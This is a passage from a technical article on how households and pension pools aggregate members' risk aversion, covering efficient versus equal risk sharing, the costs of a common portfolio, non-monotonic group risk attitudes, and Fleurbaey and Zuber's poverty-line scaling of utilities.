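A fair way to compare the two kinds of division is to use a total at which each member gets the same amount under both. If the members have γ of 1 and 4 and equal λ, an efficient division of a total of 2 gives each member 1, as an equal split does. But the group's γ at that total depends on how the members can divide other totals. It is 1.6, the harmonic mean, if they can divide them efficiently, and 2.5, the arithmetic mean, if they must split them equally.

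The reason is that the group's attitude to a small gamble depends on who would bear it. If the total rises or falls slightly from 2, an equal split passes half of the change to each member. An efficient division passes 80 per cent of it to the bolder member, whose absolute tolerance is 1, and 20 per cent to the cautious member, whose absolute tolerance is 0.25. The group's γ at this point is the average of the members' γ weighted by these parts:

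- equal split: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5
- efficient division: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

Jensen and Nielsen remark that any harmonic average of the members' γ is also an arithmetic average with different weights, which here are the members' parts of an extra unit. With unequal shares also, wherever fixed percentages coincide with the efficient division, the group's γ is the share-weighted arithmetic mean under the fixed percentages and the share-weighted harmonic mean under efficient sharing. The harmonic mean is lower unless all the γs are equal.

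Dividing a gamble efficiently instead of equally lowers the cautious member's risk premium by more than it raises the bolder member's. For a small gamble on the total with variance σ², an equal split gives the bolder member a premium of 0.125σ² and the cautious member a premium of 0.5σ². Under the efficient division, the bolder member's premium rises to 0.32σ² and the cautious member's falls to 0.08σ². The sum falls from 0.625σ² to 0.4σ², the same ratio as 2.5 to 1.6.

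For larger gambles, the difference can reverse the group's choice. Suppose the group can have a sure total of 2 or an even chance of 8 or 1. If the members must split equally, the gamble is worth a sure total of 1.54, so they should reject it. If they can divide the total efficiently with the same λ, the gamble is worth 2.15, so they should accept it. The cautious member would then receive 0.72 of a total of 1 and, in return, give up most of the upside, receiving 1.59 of a total of 8. Compared with an equal split, the gamble's value to the cautious member rises from a sure 0.63 to 0.89, while its value to the bolder member falls from 1.41 to 1.33.

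This comparison holds for any gamble against a sure total of 2. The best division of any total gives a weighted sum of utilities at least as high as the equal split does, and the two sums are equal when the total is 2. So if the equal-split group prefers a gamble to a sure 2, the freely dividing group does too.

For a given λ, being free to divide the total does not make a group bolder at every total. In the example, the freely dividing group is the more cautious one above a total of about 4.1. At a total of 20, the equal-split group has a γ of 1.00 and the freely dividing group has a γ of 1.08. The equal split gives the cautious member 10, at which their marginal utility is negligible, while the efficient division gives them only 2.06, at which they still have some influence. If λ were instead set so that an equal division of 20 was efficient, γ at that total would again be 2.5 for the equal-split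 group and 1.6 for the freely dividing group.

Pratt and Zeckhauser show that sharing in constant proportions after fixed side payments is efficient for every set of weights only if the members' absolute risk tolerances are linear in wealth with the same slope. Members with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) meet this condition only if they all have the same coefficient γ.

Side payments can recover much of the benefit lost under rigid percentages. *Linear versus Nonlinear Allocation Rules in Risk Sharing under Financial Fairness* considers rules that give each member a fixed sum plus a percentage of any surplus or shortfall. In one example, three people with γ of 2, 5 and 10 each contribute an asset worth 50 to a pool and have another 50 outside it. The best rule of this kind gives each person 50 if the pool is worth 150, and splits any difference from 150 among them at 61.5, 25.6 and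 12.8 per cent. These percentages are close to proportional to their absolute risk tolerances at that point, which are 50, 20 and 10.

The most cautious member would pay up to 8.7 to join on these terms rather than hold the original asset. Under the fully efficient rule, that member would pay up to 8.9, so the simpler rule does nearly as well. The boldest member would have to be paid 1.2 to join, because the pool offers no diversification and the extra risk is more than that member wants at the going price.

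### What one portfolio costs two investors

Jensen and Nielsen measure the loss to people who have to invest together and share the result in fixed proportions. Their example is pension savers whose employment contract or national law puts them in a common fund. These savers can sometimes offset the fund's choices with their own money, but a cautious saver may be unable to sell shares short, and a bold one may be unable to borrow.

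In the model, investors can trade continuously between a bank account and one risky asset. The asset's Sharpe ratio η, its mean excess return divided by the standard deviation, is 0.3 a year, and the horizon T is 5 or 25 years. The measure of loss is the wealth equivalent, the amount that, invested freely, would make an investor as well off as one unit in the common pool. An investor with a wealth equivalent of 0.9 would give up to 10 per cent of their savings to leave the pool.

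Suppose the manager runs the pool as a single CRRA investor with risk aversion γ̄ would. For a member whose own risk aversion is γ, the wealth equivalent is

exp[−(1/(2γ)) × (1 − γ/γ̄)² × η²T].

Investors lose far more from taking too much risk than from taking too little. Over 5 years, an investor with γ = 10 in a portfolio meant for γ = 1 has a wealth equivalent of 0.161, a loss of 84 per cent, while an investor with γ = 1 in a portfolio meant for γ = 10 loses 17 per cent. Over 25 years, the first investor loses more than 99.9 per cent and the second loses 60 per cent. Jensen and Nielsen use these figures to argue against the common suggestion that a fund should maximise its long-run growth rate, which amounts to adopting γ̄ = 1. A saver with γ = 5 in such a fund loses about half of their wealth equivalent in 5 years and 97 per cent in 25.

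As a compromise, Jensen and Nielsen look for the γ̄ at which both investors lose the same proportion. This γ̄ is the geometric mean, √(γ₁γ₂), and does not depend on how much money each investor put in. Substituting it into the formula gives a common wealth equivalent of exp[−½(√τ₁ − √τ₂)²η²T], where the τs are the investors' relative tolerances. The table shows Jensen and Nielsen's results as losses and adds the pair 1 and 4, calculated the same way.

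| The two investors' γ | Compromise γ̄ | Loss to each over 5 years | Loss to each over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 5.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 and 10 | 5.5 | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 and 8 | 4.0 | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.7 | 3.8% | 17.6% |
| 1 and 4 | 2.0 | 5.5% | 24.5% |
| 1 and 10 | 3.2 | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| 0.5 and 10 | 2.2 | 23.8% | 74.2% |

The losses depend on the gap between the square roots of the investors' risk tolerances, so the gap between their γs predicts the losses poorly. Two investors with γ of 3 and 10 both want to hold fairly little in stocks, and they lose less by pooling than two investors with γ of 0.5 and 1, who want to hold very different amounts.

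A manager can do somewhat better by maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities under the fixed split. The best policy then varies the mix of assets over time. It protects the pool in bad markets, as the cautious investor would wish, and takes more risk in good ones, as the formula for fixed percentages implies. Jensen and Nielsen solve for this policy numerically and choose the weights so that both investors still lose the same proportion. Compared with the geometric-mean rule, it saves each investor 0.5 per cent of initial wealth when the γs are 1 and 4, 2.1 per cent when they are 1 and 10, and almost nothing when both are 3 or more. Most of the loss therefore comes from the fixed split and would remain under any investment policy.

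Jensen and Nielsen also say that the common result differs from what each investor would have achieved alone mainly in very good and very bad markets. Their figures support this when the investors' γ values are 5 and 10, where the two results are within 10 per cent of each other almost all the time. When the values are 1 and 5, the probability that the results are that close is only 19 per cent for the bolder investor and 44 per cent for the cautious one.

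This comparison assumes that investors would choose perfectly on their own and pay nothing to do so. Real savers make mistakes and pay fees, and a common fund can reduce both. A fund can keep most of these benefits while offering a few portfolios instead of one. Balter, Garcia and Schweizer report in *Clustering pension participants based on risk aversion seems sufficient for collective investment* that sorting savers into a few groups by risk aversion brings all of them close to the best attainable welfare. According to Netspar's *Welfare effects of collective investment for heterogeneous agents*, a summary of the same Dutch research, a small menu of portfolios also avoids the cost and complexity of a personal strategy for every saver.

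Jensen and Nielsen's formula shows why a few groups are enough. If savers with γ between 1 and 10 share a single compromise portfolio, those at the extremes lose 40.9 per cent over 25 years. Two portfolios can reduce the largest loss to 12.3 per cent, and three, with savers divided at γ of about 1.7 and 3.4, can reduce it to 5.7 per cent.

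## When a more tolerant member makes the group less tolerant

A couple that maximises a weighted sum of utilities with constant Pareto weights may sell shares when the more cautious spouse becomes more willing to take risks. This failure of monotonicity can occur whether the members split the payoff equally or divide it efficiently. Differentiating the formulas for the group's risk attitude shows when it occurs.

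Holding the weights constant means using the usual CRRA formula for each member's utility and keeping λ the same when γ changes. The weighted marginal utility of a member who receives x is then λx^(−γ). Changing a member's risk aversion γ therefore also changes how much the member counts in the sum, except at x = 1, where the weighted marginal utility is λ for any γ.

### Equal shares and common outcomes

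If every member receives c, the group's γ is the average of the members' γ with weights λ_i c^(−γ_i). Let w_j be member j's influence, meaning j's weight as a fraction of all the weights. A small rise in γ_j raises the average directly, in proportion to w_j. It also changes j's weight, because the derivative of c^(−γ_j) with respect to γ_j is −ln c × c^(−γ_j). Together the two effects give

dγ_group/dγ_j = w_j × [1 − (γ_j − γ_group) ln c].

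The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect, and the other term is the effect of the member's change in influence. If c is above 1, ln c is positive, and a member who becomes more cautious loses influence. If that member is already more cautious than the group, this loss lowers the average. The reduction is larger than the direct effect when γ_j exceeds γ_group by more than 1/ln c.

The table shows a couple with equal Pareto weights who both experience c = 2. One spouse has γ = 1 throughout. The last column uses the market from the earlier examples, in which someone with γ = 1 holds 100 per cent of their wealth in shares.

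| Cautious spouse's γ | Cautious spouse's influence | Couple's γ | Couple's holding of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.02 | 98% |
| 6 | 3% | 1.15 | 87% |
| 4 | 11% | 1.33 | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.40 | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |

When the cautious spouse's γ falls from 6 to 3, the couple's γ rises from 1.15 to 1.40, and the couple cuts its holding of shares from 87 to 71 per cent. This happens because the cautious spouse's influence grows from 3 to 20 per cent, which more than offsets the fall in that spouse's γ. If the influence had stayed at 3 per cent, the couple's γ would have fallen to 1.06. A further fall in the cautious spouse's γ to 2 lowers the couple's γ to 1.33. The couple's γ is also 1.33 when the cautious spouse's γ is 4, so an economist who knew everything else about the couple could not tell from its portfolio whether that spouse's γ was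 2 or 4.

All these portfolios lie between the ones the spouses would choose alone, so none can be changed to make both spouses better off. Harsanyi's unanimity condition holds throughout. The problem is how the couple responds to a change in one spouse's preferences.

With equal weights and c above 1, the couple's γ peaks when the cautious spouse's γ is 1.28/ln c above the bolder spouse's, and the peak is only 0.28/ln c above the bolder spouse's γ. If the bolder spouse's γ is 1, the couple's γ can't exceed 1.40 at c = 2 or 1.12 at c = 10, however cautious the other spouse is.

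These limits become implausibly tight when c is an income in dollars. Suppose a couple lives on 50,000 dollars and the bolder spouse has γ = 2. The couple's γ cannot exceed 2.03, however cautious the other spouse is. If the other spouse has γ = 3, making that spouse slightly more tolerant makes the couple more cautious, because the gap of 1 is far above 1/ln c, which is 0.09. If we measure the same income in units of 50,000 dollars, c is 1, the couple's γ is 2.5, and making either spouse more tolerant makes the couple more tolerant.

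When c is below 1, a change in the bolder member's γ, rather than the cautious member's, can move the group's γ in the opposite direction, because the bolder member's influence rises with their own γ. With c = 0.5, equal weights and a cautious member with γ = 8, raising the bolder member's γ from 1 to 6 lowers the group's γ from 7.95 to 7.60, because that member gains influence while remaining bolder than the group.

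The formula for fixed percentages is the same, except that ln x_j replaces ln c, where x_j is the amount that member j receives. Two members of the same pool can then respond differently when one receives more than one unit and the other receives less.

### Efficient division

When the members divide the total efficiently, no member's influence depends directly on marginal utility, and the group's relative tolerance is the average of the members' τ, weighted by their shares. Raising one member's τ would always raise this average if the shares stayed the same, but with constant λ the shares change.

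The efficient payoffs are x_i = (λ_i/V'(W))^(τ_i). Suppose τ_j rises slightly. At the old V'(W), member j's payoff would change at the rate

C = x_j ln x_j / τ_j

for each unit of τ_j. If x_j is above 1, C is positive, so j's claim on the total grows. The total is fixed, so V'(W) has to rise until the members have together given up C again. Each gives up a part in proportion to their absolute tolerance, τ_i x_i. The average relative tolerance of the people giving up this money, weighted by how much they give, is

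M = Σ τ_i² x_i / Σ τ_i x_i.

The group's absolute tolerance therefore gains x_j from the direct effect and τ_j C from the extra money that goes to j, and loses MC from the money that everyone gives up. Adding these and dividing by the total gives

dτ_group/dτ_j = (x_j/W) × [1 + ln x_j (1 − M/τ_j)].

The sign can be negative in two situations. In the first, a cautious member receives more than 1, so becoming more tolerant increases that member's share of the total, but τ_j remains well below M. In the second, a bold member receives less than 1/e (about 0.37), and becoming bolder reduces that member's already small share.

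The next table illustrates the first situation with a total of 20, equal weights and a bolder member with γ = 1.

| Cautious member's γ | Cautious member's τ | Cautious member receives | Group relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.06 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.900 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 5.85 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 1.000 |

When the cautious member's γ falls from 4 to 2, the direct effect alone would raise the group's tolerance from 0.923 to 0.949. But the cautious member's share of the total also rises, from 10 to 20 per cent. This moves money from a member with a tolerance of 1 to one with a tolerance of 0.5, which lowers the group's tolerance to 0.900. The group's tolerance is lowest, at 0.898, when the cautious member's γ is about 1.75. As γ falls further, the two members are so alike that moving money between them matters little, and the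 direct effect raises the group's tolerance.

Efficient sharing makes the reversal smaller in this example. If the members had to split the total of 20 equally, the same fall in γ from 4 to 2 would reduce the group's tolerance from 0.997 to 0.917. With exponential utility, efficient sharing removes the reversal. The members' absolute tolerances are then constants that add up to the group's, so when one member's tolerance rises, the group's rises by the same amount, however the members' shares change.

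Mazzocco (2004), in *Saving, Risk Sharing, and Preferences for Risk*, found reversals of this kind in one of the first models to treat a saving household as several people who make efficient decisions together. In Aliyev's account of the model, the spouses consume separately, their wages are uncertain, and they can save only in a riskless asset. Saving less therefore means bearing more risk, and the couple may save less after one spouse becomes more risk-averse. Precautionary saving depends on the curvature of marginal utility as well as on risk aversion, so lower saving alone would not show that the couple had become more risk-tolerant. But Mazzocco also proved that the household's risk tolerance can rise when the less risk-averse spouse becomes more risk-averse.

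Mazzocco's theorem corresponds to the case where the bold member receives very little. Suppose the total is 0.11, the weights are equal, and the cautious member has γ = 4. If the bolder member's γ rises from 1 to 2, the group's tolerance rises from 0.251 to 0.273. At γ = 1, the bolder member receives about a thousandth of the total and barely affects the group's tolerance. The bolder member receives a tenth as much as the cautious member at γ = 2, and is still twice as tolerant.

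Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013), in *Collective risk aversion*, study the same question for two CRRA members who share efficiently. They show that when one member becomes more tolerant, the group's tolerance may rise at some levels of total wealth and fall at others. They describe the graph of the group's tolerance against one member's as either rising throughout or rising and then falling.

The derivative above gives a graph that rises and then falls when the total is small. With a total of 0.11, equal weights and one member with a tolerance of 1, the group's tolerance is 1.00, 1.09 and 1.02 when the other member's is 1, 2 and 3. At a total of 20, the graph falls and then rises, as the table shows. With equal weights and one member at γ = 1, this happens at every total above about 3.7. The list of two shapes is therefore incomplete under the usual formula with constant λ, and must rest on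 a narrower range of wealth or a different scaling of the utilities.

### Larger groups and wider differences

Jouini and colleagues also study how larger groups respond when individual tolerances become more concentrated on high values or more dispersed. They also examine groups that must share equally. The formula for equal shares shows why it matters how a population becomes more tolerant.

Suppose ten people with equal weights each receive 2. Five have γ = 1 and five have γ = 6, which gives the group a γ of 1.15. If one of the cautious members moves to γ = 1, the group's γ falls to 1.10. If that member moves only to γ = 3, the group's γ rises to 1.21, even though the member has become more tolerant. This happens because a member who moves from the cautious end to the middle gains influence but is still more cautious than the group.

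Under equal shares, a stronger condition does guarantee that the group becomes more tolerant. The number of people at each level of γ must change by a factor that is larger at more tolerant levels. Each level's influence then changes by the same factor as its number of people, apart from a rescaling common to all levels, so influence shifts towards the tolerant members and the group's γ falls. Moving a member from γ = 6 to γ = 1 meets this condition, but moving one from 6 to 3 does not, because it increases the number of people at 3 and leaves the number at 1 unchanged.

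Under equal shares, if every member's γ falls by the same amount, so does the group's, because all the weights change by the same factor. But if every member's γ falls by the same proportion, the group's can rise. For example, if two members have equal weights, γ of 0.1 and 3, and a payoff of 4 each, the group's γ is 0.15. If both members' γ halves, the group's rises to 0.22. Constant weights can therefore violate even Hayashi's axiom that society must become more risk-averse when everybody does. Under efficient sharing with equal weights, by contrast, doubling every member's tolerance leaves all the payoffs unchanged and doubles the group's tolerance.

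Greater dispersion in the members' risk aversion can either raise or lower the group's risk tolerance. In the table, the two members have equal weights and their average γ is always 3.

| Total and division | Group γ if members have 3 and 3 | Group γ if members have 2 and 4 | Group γ if members have 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, split equally | 3.00 | 3.60 | 4.76 |
| 1, divided efficiently | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.52 |
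| 2, split equally | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2, divided efficiently | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 4, split equally | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.24 |
| 4, divided efficiently | 3.00 | 2.49 | 1.33 |

With an equal split, a wider gap makes the group more cautious at a total of 1, where the cautious member has more influence, and bolder at a total of 4. With efficient division, a wider gap makes the group bolder at all three totals, since the cautious member can pass more of the risk to someone who minds it less. At a very small total, though, a wider gap makes the group more cautious even with efficient division. For example, members with γ of 2 and 4 who efficiently divide a total of 0.11 have a group γ of 3.67.

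*Intra-Household Risk Sharing in Collective Portfolio Choice Models* (Inkmann, Michaelides and Zhang, 2026) uses a calibrated life-cycle model of couples with two incomes. In the model, a couple takes substantially more financial risk when the partners' γ values are further apart around the same average. The paper also reports that risk sharing affects the portfolio more than risk diversification does.

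Part of this effect comes from holding the average γ constant. Two members with γ of 3 have an average tolerance of 0.33, while members with γ of 1 and 5 have an average tolerance of 0.6. If the average τ is held constant instead, spreading the members' tolerances apart doesn't change the group's tolerance at a total that they divide equally. For example, members with tolerances of 0.25 and 0.75 and equal weights have a group tolerance of 0.5 at a total of 2, the same as two members with 0.5 each. At a total of 20 their group tolerance is 0.69, and at 0.2 it is 0.27.

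### A couple that changes its mind twice

In Aliyev's main example, a couple makes a single choice between a good worth 5 for certain and a gamble that gives a good worth 60 with probability 0.1 and one worth 1 otherwise. Both spouses enjoy the whole good, and the couple maximises the unweighted sum of their expected utilities. One spouse has γ = 0.08 and would take the gamble. The couple gambles if the other spouse's γ is also 0.08, chooses the sure 5 if it is 0.8, and gambles again if it is 8.

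| Second spouse's γ | Couple's utility from the gamble | Couple's utility from the sure 5 | Couple's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11.4 | 9.6 | gamble |
| 0.8 | 11.3 | 11.7 | sure 5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 4.8 | gamble |

The couple chooses the sure 5 only if the second spouse's γ is between about 0.39 and 1.56, the two values at which the couple is indifferent. The couple therefore takes the gamble if the second spouse's γ is 2, just as it does if that γ is 0.2.

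The result also depends on the size of the payoffs, although neither spouse's own choice does. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the first spouse's preference for the gamble, measured in utility, is about eight times as strong. No value of γ then makes the second spouse's preference for the sure option strong enough to outweigh it, so the couple always gambles.

Aliyev finds the same pattern in portfolios. In one simulation, a couple has a wealth of 2, equal weights and one spouse with γ = 4. The risky asset has an average excess return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The couple puts 62 per cent of its wealth into this asset if the other spouse also has γ = 4, 57 per cent if the other has γ = 6, and 60 per cent if the other has γ = 10. Alone, a spouse with γ = 6 would choose about 42 per cent, and one with γ = 10 about 25 per cent. The formula for equal shares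 predicts 62.5, 56.8 and 61.1 per cent for the couple. These predictions are close to the simulated results and show the same reversal, even though the formula strictly applies only to small risks.

The problem also occurs when the spouse whose γ varies has a larger Pareto weight. Aliyev simulates a couple in which that spouse has 80 per cent of the weight, and the couple again eventually takes more risk as that spouse becomes more cautious. By the formula for equal shares, the couple's risky share is lowest, at about 50 per cent, when that spouse's γ is 6.5, and rises back to 57 per cent at γ = 10. The pattern also appears when returns are uniformly rather than normally distributed.

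Aliyev explains the reversal by how strongly each spouse wants to change the couple's portfolio. This is measured by the derivative of the spouse's expected utility with respect to the risky share, taken at the share the couple has chosen. Aliyev proves that the couple's risky share falls as a spouse's risk aversion rises if and only if this derivative also falls. When the couple's risky share is 57 per cent, the derivative is negative for a spouse with γ = 6, so that spouse would prefer a smaller share. A spouse with γ = 10 would prefer a much smaller share, but the derivative is less than a third as large in magnitude, because that spouse's utility function is almost flat at a consumption of around 2.

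Two conditions restore monotonicity in Aliyev's model. For CRRA spouses, it is sufficient that wealth equals 1 and the riskless interest rate is zero. Let x̃ be the excess return and α the risky share. The derivative for a spouse is then E[x̃(1 + αx̃)^(−γ)], and it changes with γ at the rate

−E[x̃ ln(1 + αx̃) (1 + αx̃)^(−γ)].

Both x̃ and the logarithm have the same sign as the return, so their product is never negative and the derivative always falls as γ rises. But this result depends on the level of wealth. Aliyev finds reversals for the more cautious spouse when wealth is 2 and for the bolder spouse when wealth is 0.5.

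The other condition concerns exponential utility, with constant absolute risk aversion A. If the less risk-averse spouse becomes more risk-averse, the couple always reduces its risky share. This is because an exponential member's marginal utility is e^(−Ac), which equals 1 at c = 0, so the term in brackets in the counterpart of the derivative for equal shares becomes 1 − (A_j − A_group)c. Since consumption is positive, this term can be negative only for a member who is more risk-averse than the group. The same does not hold under CRRA, because ln c can be positive or negative.

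Aliyev contrasts this condition with Mazzocco's theorem, in which a household can become more risk-tolerant when its less risk-averse spouse becomes more cautious. The two results are compatible because Aliyev's condition applies to exponential utility and a shared good, whereas Mazzocco's couples divide private consumption.

Some empirical work has assumed monotonicity. Aliyev cites a 2015 study of American couples by Yilmazer and Lich, who model the household as maximising a weighted sum of expected utilities. They derive from this model the hypothesis that a household invests more in risky assets when the spouse with more bargaining power is more risk-tolerant. The hypothesis may well be true of real couples, but it does not follow from the model, so evidence for or against it would neither confirm nor refute the model. Aliyev proposes replacing the weighted sum with a rule based on the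 spouses' risk premiums.

### Why risk aversion does not fix the strength of a preference

Aliyev took the gamble between 60 and 1 from *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018), which is on a different subject, individuals whose choices are partly random. In the standard approach, the random utility model, economists add a random error to each option's utility, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. The probability of choosing the gamble then depends on the difference between the two expected utilities relative to the typical size of the errors.

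A person with CRRA utility prefers this gamble to the sure 5 if their γ is below 0.19, and prefers the sure 5 if it is above. A more risk-averse person should therefore be less likely to gamble. But with the most common error distribution on its standard scale, the probability of gambling falls from 71 per cent at γ = 0.08 to 22 per cent at γ = 0.8, then rises to 47 per cent at γ = 8. In their 2015 working paper, Apesteguia and Ballester put the turning point at γ = 0.75 and show that larger payoffs move it towards 0.19, where the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 5.

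The random errors play the same role here as the first spouse in Aliyev's example. In both cases, a person's preference has to outweigh something else on a fixed utility scale, and a very risk-averse person's preference is weak on that scale. The next table shows why. Its last column is the expected utility of the gamble minus the utility of the sure 5.

| γ | Utility gain from 1 to 5 | Utility gain from 5 to 60 | Second gain divided by first | Gamble minus sure 5 |
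|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3.69 | 42.2 | 11.4 | +0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 4.44 | 2.3 | −1.26 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | −0.13 |

An individual who compares the options without error needs only the ratio of the two utility gains. The gamble is nine times as likely to give 1 as 60, so it is worth taking if the ratio is above 9. The ratio falls steadily as γ rises, so the person's choice changes only once. But the gains also shrink. If no payoff is below 1 and γ is above 1, all the utilities lie between −1/(γ − 1) and 0, so no two options can differ much in utility when γ is large.

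The distortion affects estimates of risk aversion. Using the choices of 253 subjects in an earlier experiment, Apesteguia and Ballester estimate an average γ of 0.66 with the random utility model. When they add the random error to γ instead of to the utilities, the estimate rises to 0.75. Among the most risk-averse subjects, it rises from 1.46 to 1.87. With errors in γ, each random draw produces a person with a definite attitude to risk, and the strength of that person's preference no longer matters.

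The ratios in the table come from Pratt's theorem. As Curello and colleagues state it, one person is less risk-averse than another if they rank sure outcomes in the same way and, for any three outcomes in increasing order, the ratio of the upper utility gain to the lower one is at least as high for the first person. Multiplying someone's utilities by a constant doesn't change these ratios. Comparisons of risk aversion therefore don't measure the size of anyone's utility gains, but the sum of several people's utilities depends on that size.

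Curello and colleagues connect the theorem to a general problem about sums. A function is single-crossing if it never becomes negative after reaching zero or above, and never returns to zero after becoming positive. The utility of a sure payoff minus the expected utility of a gamble is single-crossing in γ, because if one person prefers the sure payoff, anyone more cautious does too. But the sum of two single-crossing functions can cross zero repeatedly. In 2012 Quah and Strulovici found the condition under which every weighted sum is single-crossing. Their condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, requires that whenever one function is negative and another is positive, the size of the negative one relative to the positive one does not grow as the variable rises.

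For one person, the terms of the sum are the differences in utility between the sure payoff and each possible result of the gamble, and the weights are probabilities. Curello and colleagues show that these terms are each single-crossing and satisfy the condition exactly when a higher value of the variable means greater risk aversion in Pratt's sense. A single expected-utility maximiser who becomes more cautious therefore never returns to a gamble they have rejected.

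In a group, each term belongs to a different person, and only one term changes. Suppose the first spouse prefers the gamble by a fixed amount of utility, while the second prefers the sure payoff by an amount that depends on γ₂. Quah and Strulovici's condition then requires that the second spouse's preference never weaken as γ₂ rises, but in the example it weakens from 1.27 at γ₂ = 0.75 to 0.13 at γ₂ = 8. Whenever this preference weakens, some choice of Pareto weights puts the first spouse's fixed preference between the two values. With those weights, the couple rejects the gamble at first but accepts it when the second spouse becomes more cautious.

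## Rules meant to keep the group in step with its members

Economists still usually model a group by adding its members' utilities with fixed weights, which Chen and colleagues describe as standard in research on risk sharing and portfolio choice. To prevent the resulting reversals, some economists have proposed a different scale for the utilities. Others add amounts of money instead, or combine the members' choices directly. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule that does not maximise a weighted sum of utilities violates either expected utility theory or unanimity.

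### Equal marginal utility at a reference level

With constant weights, a change in a member's γ also changes that member's marginal utility everywhere except at x = 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, propose choosing that point deliberately. They pick a consumption level z, which they interpret as a poverty line, and divide each person's utility by its marginal utility at z. The group then maximises the expected value of

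u₁(x₁)/u₁'(z) + … + uₙ(xₙ)/uₙ'(z).

For a CRRA member, u'(z) = z^(−γ), so each term equals

z × (x/z)^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

This is the usual CRRA formula with consumption measured in multiples of z, and all members have equal weight. The results for constant weights therefore apply here too, with z in place of one unit of money. For example, suppose a couple has a shared consumption of 2, one spouse has γ = 1, and the other's γ falls from 6 to 3. If z = 1, the couple cuts its holding of shares from 87 to 71 per cent. If z = 2, the couple's γ is the simple average of the spouses', and the holding rises from 29 to 50 per cent.

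Fleurbaey and Zuber give two arguments for this scale. One starts from the requirement that moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes society worse, provided neither person crosses the line. If one person's weighted marginal utility at the line were higher than another's, it would still be higher with the first person slightly above the line and the second slightly below it. A small transfer from the first to the second would then lower the weighted sum. To rule this out for every pair of people, everyone's weighted marginal utility at the line must be equal. The argument assumes that nobody is risk-loving, since a risk lover's marginal utility could be high at large incomes.

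A more demanding principle would count every transfer from a richer to a poorer person as harmless. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this conflicts with unanimity under expected utility whenever two people's utility functions differ in shape. With z = 1, for example, someone with γ = 1 who has 3 has a marginal utility of 0.33, while someone with γ = 4 who has 2 has a marginal utility of 0.06, so moving money to the poorer person lowers the sum of their utilities.

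The other argument compares populations that face the same risk. If everyone always has the same consumption, Fleurbaey and Zuber hold that replacing one member with a more risk-averse person cannot make society better off, because that person would give up more to avoid the risk. They also assume a critical level of consumption. When everyone is at this level, adding one more person at the same level makes society neither better nor worse. All the utility functions must then have the same value at the critical level. If two curves crossed there, the more risk-averse person's curve would be higher on one side, and society would gain from swapping that person in. The curves must therefore touch without crossing, so they have the same slope. This argument does not need the assumption that nobody is risk-loving.

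Someone who regards risk aversion as a taste like any other could deny that it makes a person worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that neutrality is impossible, because no scaling of utility gives people with different attitudes to risk the same expected utility from every risk they share.

Because the curves touch at z, raising a member's γ lowers the scaled utility of every outcome except z. When the group compares a sure z for everyone with a gamble of any size, making a member more cautious can therefore only make the gamble less attractive. This scaling prevents the reversal in Aliyev's example, where a couple switches from a gamble to a sure 5 and back as the second spouse becomes more cautious. With z = 5, the couple gambles if the second spouse's γ is 0.08 and takes the sure 5 if it is 0.8 or 8.

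The repair gives very cautious members great power over gambles that could leave them well below z. On the new scale, an extra unit of money at z counts as 1 for everybody. The first spouse's preference for the gamble counts as 1.0. The second spouse's preference for the sure 5 counts as 4.6 if that spouse's γ is 0.8, and about 50,000 if γ is 8.

### How far from the level the guarantee reaches

Fleurbaey and Zuber also ask when a group that divides its total efficiently becomes more risk-averse if a more cautious person takes a member's place. Their Proposition 2 uses the utility function (κ + x)^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is defined even at zero consumption. As κ shrinks to zero, this approaches CRRA, and the result holds whenever average consumption lies between

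e^(−ρ)z and e^(ρ)z, where ρ = 1/(γ_max/γ_min − 1).

Here γ_max and γ_min are the highest and lowest values of γ in the group, including both people in the comparison. If γ ranges from 2 to 4, ρ is 1 and the interval runs from about 0.37z to 2.72z.

The proof bounds how much money a change in one member's tolerance can move between members. Under this scaling, everyone receives z when the average is z, so a small change in one member's tolerance moves no money and has only a direct effect. The indirect effect, which comes from moving money, grows with the distance from z and with the differences between members. For an equal split, the derivative of the group's γ gives a similar guarantee, with 1/(γ_max − γ_min) in place of ρ.

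| Range of γ in the group | Guaranteed interval, efficient division | Guaranteed interval, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.05z to 20z | 0.37z to 2.72z |
| 2 to 4 | 0.37z to 2.72z | 0.61z to 1.65z |
| 2 to 8 | 0.72z to 1.40z | 0.85z to 1.18z |
| 1 to 10 | 0.89z to 1.12z | 0.89z to 1.12z |

These intervals are conservative. For two people with γ of 2 and 4 who divide consumption efficiently, reversals begin only when average consumption falls below about 0.14z or rises above about 6.6z. For a couple with these same values of γ who share their consumption, reversals begin at about 1.9z. Still, a household that grows much richer, or a pension fund that invests for decades, can leave the range in which the rule works.

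Proposition 2 also covers some changes at any distance from z. The result holds if the group is poorer than z on average and both people in the comparison are more cautious than everyone else, or if the group is richer than z on average and both are bolder than everyone else. It can still fail when a cautious member belongs to a rich group or a bold member belongs to a poor one.

The scale also affects how much each member gets. Suppose the poverty line z is 10 and two members have γ of 1 and 4. They split a total of 20 equally. Of a total of 40, the less risk-averse member gets 27.2 and the other gets 12.8, while of a total of 10 they get 2.8 and 7.2. Members never end up on opposite sides of the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that the rule has an uncomfortable consequence for health policy. If illness makes people more risk-averse, as some evidence suggests, the rule recommends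 incomplete cover of medical costs for people above the poverty line and more than full cover for those below it. They add that other utilitarian scales would also penalise the sick at high incomes.

### Scaling from the worst outcome to the best
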